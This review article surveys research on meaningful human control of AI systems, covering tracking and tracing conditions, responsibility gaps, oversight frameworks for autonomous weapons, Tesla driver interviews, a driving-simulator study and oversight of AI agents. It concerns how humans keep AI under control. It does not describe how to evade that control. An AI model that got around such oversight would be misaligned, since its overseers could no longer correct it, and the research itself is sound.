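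To support the forward link, designers can draw up a value hierarchy, a diagram that starts with a broad value, specifies what it means in a particular setting, and ends with concrete design requirements. In hiring, for example, "fair treatment" might become "score only abilities that the job requires", which might then become "do not use facial expressions". An engineer who wants to drop the last requirement can see which value is at stake. Investigators can later use the diagram to find out why the designers made a choice.

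Explanations also support the forward link if designers tailor them to their audience. In the paper's example, a car recognises an accident, slows down and pulls off the road. It should then remind the driver of her duty to help any victims, which is more useful to her at that moment than an account of the recognition software. An employer needs an explanation that connects an applicant's performance with the competence the job requires.

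Kozlovski discusses a case in which such an explanation is missing. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of software. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not directly responsible in any of three senses. He does not deserve blame, because he could not know that he was discriminating. He cannot answer for the rejection, because he does not know why the software recommended it. The decision also does not reveal anything discriminatory in his own values.

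An explanation of April's score might have exposed the bias. But Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski quotes, thinks explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps. Herbert's case gives this view some support, because even if nobody could explain April's score, good records might lead investigators to the people who chose the training data or accredited the software without testing it properly.

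### Many hands and many things

Links of this kind are hard to follow when many people contribute to a decision, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, but he can override it. Before flying, he has a duty to check that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do. Even then he relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, and if one of them has failed in their duty, responsibility for a crash may lie with that person instead. The two philosophers conclude that designers must not make checks like the pilot's impossible or unduly difficult.

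The problem of many things arises because technologies also affect one another. A car might crash because of a sensor, a processor, the brakes or an unexpected interaction between them, and different people made the decisions behind each part. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest two tools to help analyse such cases. Researchers have used information theory to quantify how much a human causally contributes to an outcome, but their models still depend on simplifying assumptions. Actor-network theory, from the social sciences, traces how people and objects produce a result together. In a well-known example, a door closer shuts the door gently even when people barge through, so they have left a small act of politeness to a device. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to think carefully before handing moral tasks to technology in this way.

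The 2022 paper acknowledges that the fourth property may be stricter than the 2018 tracing condition, which required no logs and only one person with the proper understanding. The 2022 paper expects moral understanding from at least everyone who makes morally significant decisions about the system. It also requires links that others can inspect, because without them nobody could check whether a system meets the tracing condition.

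For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is meant partly to identify someone to blame for harm, but it also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* goes further, treating prevention as more important than blame. It describes the main task as closing a "control gap", which means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

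### Are the properties necessary?

The authors consider the four properties necessary "from a design perspective", because they believe that a system completely missing any one of them would not be under meaningful human control. They do not think the properties are sufficient, since a system could have all four and still not be fully under such control. Each property is a matter of degree and has several dimensions. The authors say that improving one of them will lead to better tracking or tracing, and so to more control.

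The necessity claim is weaker than it looks, because most systems have at least a trace of every property. At a minimum, someone can switch them off and someone knows who bought them. A driver who gets two seconds' warning when she needs four does not completely lack the third property, so the claim does not settle whether her car is under meaningful human control.

The authors support the claim by connecting the properties with tracking and tracing. For instance, if the driver and the car have incompatible representations of who is steering, the car may fail to respond to her reasons. This shows that compatible representations help. To show that they are necessary, the authors would also have to rule out other ways of meeting the tracking and tracing conditions, which abductive reasoning cannot do.

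An engineer who builds and operates a machine alone could understand it thoroughly and accept that others may blame her for its effects, yet keep no records. She would satisfy the 2018 tracing condition without the fourth property's backward link, so that condition does not make logs necessary. If she were also unaware of her responsibility, both links would be missing and tracing would fail. The paper's claim therefore holds for the property as a whole, but not for each link. The tracking condition gives a better argument for keeping records, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required a system to respond to moral reasons "demonstrably and verifiably".

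A harder case for the third property is an emergency braking system that acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Its engineers have tested it, know its limits and accept responsibility for it, and it brakes when people have good reason to want it to. The 2018 theory could still count it as being under meaningful human control, because control does not require a person to act close to the event. The authors could reply that the relevant people include the engineers, who can modify or withdraw the system. That rescues the claim, but the property would then no longer do what the authors intended, which was to ensure that someone can influence the system throughout its operation.

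Improving one property does not always increase control overall. Steering assistance may help a driver share control with her car, but if it also encourages her to speed, she may be less able to keep the car within its moral limits.

The paper offers no threshold, metric or ready-made guideline. According to the paper, these depend on the system and its context, and deciding how much of a property is enough generally takes thorough qualitative analysis. The authors hope that researchers will find answers by developing real systems with the people concerned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI agents that write software, cites the paper as "directional evidence" for aligning accountability with actual control. That description is fair, since the rule helps designers spot a mismatch between the two but not decide when they have done enough about it. *Human-controllable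 AI* (2025) similarly calls meaningful human control more a "control philosophy" than a specific, actionable theory. Researchers have since begun to build measures. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, combines questionnaires based on the properties with data on how people drive.

### Unethical use and outside oversight

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also concede that meaningful human control is not sufficient for ethical AI. It does not by itself protect human rights or the environment, and people can knowingly design or use a well-controlled system for unethical ends. An employer might, for example, set the software to reject everyone over fifty, then review each rejection and log every decision. It would be clear whom to hold responsible, but the applicants would still suffer discrimination.

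This example fits the first property badly. If the moral ODD accounts for the applicants' reasons, the employer is using the system outside it. He is fully in control only if the relevant reasons are his own. The authors allow for this, saying that a system can be under control with respect to some people and still produce results that society finds unacceptable. Veluwenkamp's view that only normative reasons count would leave less room for such cases, because a prejudice against older applicants is not a good reason to reject them.

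If the people in control can misuse a system, somebody else has to supervise them. In April 2024, Ilse Verdiesen, a lieutenant colonel, defended a doctoral thesis on human oversight of autonomous weapons (TU Delft, *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence*, 2024). In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) argued that meaningful human control alone is not enough. Engineers and soldiers usually understand control as the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and nobody has that capacity once an autonomous weapon can no longer be recalled.

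Verdiesen's framework has a technical layer, a socio-technical layer for the interaction between people and machines, and a governance layer for the institutions that supervise them. She examined each layer before, during and after a weapon's deployment, and found no process for institutions to oversee a weapon while it is in use. Without independent monitoring at that stage, a later review may be unable to confirm what happened. She placed the four properties in the socio-technical layer, alongside two other proposals for putting meaningful human control into practice. She considered all three proposals valuable for this, but concluded that they disregard governance and add nothing new about oversight.

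The 2022 paper mentions oversight procedures and recommends that people log policy decisions, so "disregard" is too strong. But it does not specify who may demand the logs, question the people named in them and impose consequences. Verdiesen applied her framework only to an aerial autonomous weapon, but the omission matters for hiring too, because the employer who rejects everyone over fifty could keep a perfect log and never have to show it to anyone.

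## Measuring the properties with drivers, and applying them to AI agents, 2024–2026

On 1 October 2024 TU Delft opened a Centre for Meaningful Human Control and launched a research handbook on the subject. The Centre connects academics and practitioners who want to design, build and assess systems under such control. According to its *Meaningful human control over autonomous AI systems*, the Centre brings together the university's expertise in the field, including AiTech's. The AiTech name was still in use in May 2026, when the team behind a driving-simulator study thanked members of both the Centre and AiTech for their suggestions. It is unclear whether AiTech still has staff or funding of its own.

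In TU Delft's invitation to the launch, *Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control* (2024), the organisers wrote that AiTech and related projects had influenced key policy documents by Dutch and EU authorities. They did not name the documents, so the claim cannot be checked from the invitation alone.

The handbook has parts on philosophy, law and engineering, and a fourth that crosses disciplines. It covers vehicles, decision-support systems, care robots and weapons. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) say they did not want to defend one notion of meaningful human control. They also warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car, unlike a human driver, cannot drive drunk.

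### Calvert's nine principles

Simeon Calvert, a traffic researcher at TU Delft, thought the field needed more agreement than that. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare. He then compared meaningful human control with five related ideas, among them Cummings's certification and Verdiesen's oversight framework. From this he derived nine principles. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions themselves. The other seven ask designers to:

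- distinguish people close to the system's operation, such as its user, from more distant ones, such as regulators;
- analyse the whole system, including how its parts interact;
- evaluate systems already in use as well as designing new ones;
- keep improving the technology and the skills of its users;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how the person and the machine share control or take turns;
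- build in redundancy, so that a single failure does not lead to catastrophe.

Calvert sorts the people and things involved into three layers. The inner layer includes the user, the technology and perhaps a remote supervisor. The middle layer includes designers, manufacturers, those who train users, and the system's surroundings. The outer layer includes government, regulators and society.

Calvert's framework gives governance a larger place than the four properties do. The properties describe what a human-AI system must have, whereas most of Calvert's principles describe who should be involved and what they should do during the system's life. If a car brakes for obstacles that are not there, a designer applying Property 3 would check whether the driver can override the brakes in time. Under Calvert's framework, the designer would also work out how the manufacturer could correct the software,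 what drivers need to learn and which authority could demand changes.

The framework is less specific in other respects, with no separate principle for a moral operational design domain (moral ODD) or for shared representations. Calvert leaves the technical means of tracking outside his paper's scope. He sketches how hospitals might apply the framework to AI diagnosis, for instance by having doctors approve each diagnosis before treatment, but he does not test it on a real system. He considers the foundations of meaningful human control "firmly established". That may be true of the theory, but an engineer cannot determine from the theory whether a given car satisfies it.

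### What Tesla drivers reported

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta are real counterparts to the imagined car in the 2022 paper. They steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (2025), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues assessed both systems using interviews that Nordhoff had collected for another purpose. They analysed 99 of the 103 interviews, excluding four in German. The interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control, so the researchers searched the transcripts for passages relevant to tracking and tracing.

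To assess tracking, the researchers looked at four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. They judged whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes it, which represented the manufacturer's expectations, and whether the driver had felt safe or trusted it, which represented the driver's.

Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both sets of expectations in more than 80% of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Some drivers credited them with preventing crashes they had not seen coming, while others described the car braking for no reason or failing to react to debris. A feature could also alarm the driver while working as intended, as when one driver's car stayed in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles.

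For tracing, the researchers considered whether drivers knew they had to stay alert with both hands on the wheel, could correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned using only one. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility. These figures cover only drivers who raised each point, so they do not show how common each habit was among all 99 drivers.

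Twenty-eight drivers said their readiness to intervene depended on which system they were using. They tended to be more watchful with FSD Beta and more relaxed with Autopilot, because they trusted it more. One described resting their hands under the wheel on the highway and jiggling it whenever the car prompted them to show they were paying attention. Suryana and colleagues concluded that the two systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control.

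That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on two debatable choices. One is that the researchers treated the driver as the responsible person because Tesla does so in its instructions. The 2022 rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, so a company cannot make a driver responsible merely by telling her that she is. If she cannot stay alert for hours beside a system that rarely errs, the system's design may be at fault. The researchers agree that assigning responsibility does not keep drivers vigilant.

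They also judged whether a car had met a driver's expectations by whether the driver felt safe. In an earlier paper on the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), they had judged the two separately and found 26 passages in which drivers felt safe about the car's braking. In seven of them, the car had not braked as the driver wanted. One driver felt safe because he or she kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. People can therefore feel safe in a car that does not track their reasons, especially if they find it easy to take over.

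### Putting the properties in a simulator

Interviews show what drivers remember, but not how they reacted when something went wrong. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, Ashwin George, Suryana and colleagues recorded what people did in a driving simulator and surveyed them on how they felt about it. They based most of the survey on the four properties.

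The 24 participants were students and researchers at TU Delft, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, and participants had no control over the pedals. They repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic.

The team compared two ways of dividing the steering:

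- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time. The driver feels what the automation is doing and can go along with it or push against it.
- In traded control, authority passes back and forth. If the driver applied more than a small force, 0.2 newton metres, the automation stopped steering. It gradually resumed once her force had stayed below that level for more than a second.

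After practising, each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each mode and in random order. Every automated drive contained a silent failure, in which the car steered into a motorcyclist's path without warning, as if its sensors had missed him, and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The team varied the motorcyclist's position so that participants could not learn where to expect him, and had told them that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

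After every automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three represented Property 2: that the car understood the driver's intentions, that the driver understood the car's behaviour, and that they were working towards the same goal. One statement about having sufficient control represented Property 3, and one about feeling responsible represented Property 4. The other two concerned safety and trust. The team did not test Property 1 because they had given both modes the same moral ODD, so comparing the modes would have revealed nothing about it.

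### One prediction out of fifteen

George and colleagues predicted eight differences in driving behaviour between the modes and found four of them. With haptic shared control, participants reacted faster to the failure, applied a lower maximum force, kept a larger time margin before a collision and took over more often. The team found no reliable difference in steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness or deviation from the automation's planned path.

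Two of the four successes, the differences in reaction times and takeovers, may come partly from how the team measured them. The team counted a reaction in shared control from the moment the driver steered against the automation, but in traded control from the moment the driver gained authority. They also defined takeovers differently in the two modes.

The team made another fifteen predictions about how behaviour would relate to the ratings. These matter more for measuring the properties, because a car can record steering forces continuously, while drivers cannot keep answering questionnaires as they drive. Only one prediction held. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (slope of the fitted relationship, β = −0.34, p = 0.001).

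Fifteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.75 false positives on average by chance alone. This result still passes under a strict correction, which lowers the threshold to about 0.3%. The other fourteen results do not rule out such links, since a study of 24 people can easily miss modest ones. Still, designers have only one behavioural signal with any support as a substitute for asking drivers, and it covers only part of Property 2.

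One of the fourteen was significant, but in the opposite direction to the team's prediction. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). This result would not be significant under the strict correction, but if it is real, a designer who tried to maximise drivers' sense of control might produce a car in which drivers react too late.

George and colleagues considered whether feeling in control had made people complacent. They pointed out that drivers gave higher ratings for control and also reacted faster under shared control, which seems to count against this. But their statistical model had separated out the effect of the driving mode, so complacency could still explain differences between drives in the same mode. They also suggested that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like control. They did not test either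 explanation.

### Feeling understood by a machine that cannot understand

The confirmed link is odd because the car could not understand anyone. Its controller followed a path the researchers had recorded in advance, and its settings never adapted to the driver. If the driver pushed the wheel, the car moved differently only because the driver was steering it.

Participants' written answers help explain why some of them nevertheless felt understood. One mentioned light resistance in the wheel, and another mentioned how promptly the automation handed over control when the driver intervened. Participants also felt understood when the car overtook or settled into its lane as they had intended. Strong resistance and returning to the lane too early had the opposite effect. Participants seem to have inferred that the car understood them when its movements matched their plans. Even a recorded path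 will often match those plans on a road where everyone has to overtake the same vehicles.

A high rating therefore cannot establish that a system has Property 2. The property requires people and AI to have compatible representations, and this controller had no representation of the driver's intentions. It also could not track her reasons, even if its planned path matched them, because the path would have stayed the same if they had changed.

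George and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not cover whether the car's planned actions matched the driver's intentions. A better test would compare those intentions with what the car's software represents. Researchers could also give participants different aims on the same stretch of road, such as overtaking or staying behind, and see whether the automation adjusts before they touch the wheel. The questionnaire is still useful for the human side of the property, because a driver who feels misunderstood may have noticed a real mismatch.

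The team suggest that designers could create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the controls carefully, without making the car more intelligent. That might make driving more pleasant, but it could also be dangerous, because a driver might wrongly believe that the car knows what she is about to do. Property 2 is supposed to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

### Responsibility, design advice and limits

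Participants rated their responsibility highly in both modes. The researchers had told them to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even though the system's limitations may have made it harder to act on that responsibility. The result is similar to Beckers and colleagues' finding that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. The ratings cover only the forward link in Property 4, and the team did not examine the backward link.

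Some participants felt more responsible because they did not trust the automation, and less responsible on quiet, straight roads. In the propositions accompanying his dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concludes that an operator will keep feeling responsible only if she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. The simulator results do not justify the word "only", but the Tesla interviews point in the same direction. If he is right, Property 4 will become harder to satisfy as cars become safer.

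George and colleagues offer three main pieces of design advice:

- Make it effortless for drivers to intervene.
- Let drivers see, hear or feel what the automation intends to do.
- Make clear who has authority, so that drivers stay appropriately engaged.

They also advise designers to focus on individual moments, such as a single correction or handover, because drivers seemed to judge the car more by these than by the whole trip. For Property 1 they recommend training and reminders of the driver's responsibility, though their experiment did not test that advice.

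Participants rated shared control higher than traded control for sufficient control, understanding the car and working together. The team treat these differences as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The version of traded control was also basic, with no warning sound or takeover requests, so a better version might have done as well.

The experiment has other limits. Nobody was in real danger, and each drive lasted less than two minutes. Participants were young and had academic backgrounds, and many had little experience of automated cars. A single question cannot capture everything in Property 3, such as workload or awareness of the surrounding traffic. The study also leaves out pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, whose reasons may matter as much as the driver's. In every failure, the human could do better than the machine. The machine may do better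 at emergency braking, where a driver who overrides it could make matters worse.

The team present their method as the main contribution. Their steps for similar experiments begin with a situation in which a person's reasons may conflict with the automation's behaviour, and end with an optional revision of the measures based on what participants wrote. A larger study could use the same method to test whether the steering-conflict result holds.

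### From cars to AI agents

A driver can grab the wheel, but an AI agent that plans and carries out many small steps may give its user no obvious moment to intervene. Baum and colleagues illustrate this problem with a research leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she checks every reply, she loses the benefit of delegating, but if she reviews only general patterns, she may discover a problem after the harm has been done.

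Baum and colleagues build on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as the intention to schedule a meeting. Distal reasons are broader and longer-term, such as a plan, a value or a professional duty. A car may slow down, merge and yield correctly, yet fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

An agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the research leader tells her agent to protect her writing time, and every week it declines a student's request for a meeting. Each refusal follows the instruction, but after two months she has neglected a student she has a duty to supervise.

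A human assistant would probably notice, having learned from colleagues and conversation what the job involves. Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on an AI agent to learn their wider aims this way, so they must state them beforehand. They propose a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints and values, together with the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to its user. The user later inspects the agent's records and its justifications for its choices, then revises the agenda. The research leader might, for example, require the agent to alert her before it refuses the same student a second time.

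The agenda resembles a moral ODD because both set moral limits before the system acts, and in both cases those limits are hard to put into words. Baum and colleagues recognise that things can go wrong when a person specifies the agenda, when it is translated for the agent, when the agent tries to comply with it, and when the person inspects the results. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not report an experiment showing that such agendas keep agents' actions in line with people's wider aims.

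Property 3 can also be applied to agents that write software. An engineer who has ten minutes to approve 5,000 lines of AI-written code has the authority to reject the code but little ability to judge it, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for every fault.

An example like this illustrates the property but does not test it. To find out whether following the property makes software safer or responsibility clearer, researchers could vary the time and information reviewers receive, and measure how many faults the reviewers catch and whether they can explain their decisions. Researchers would also have to check what reviewers can do, not just ask them whether they feel in control.
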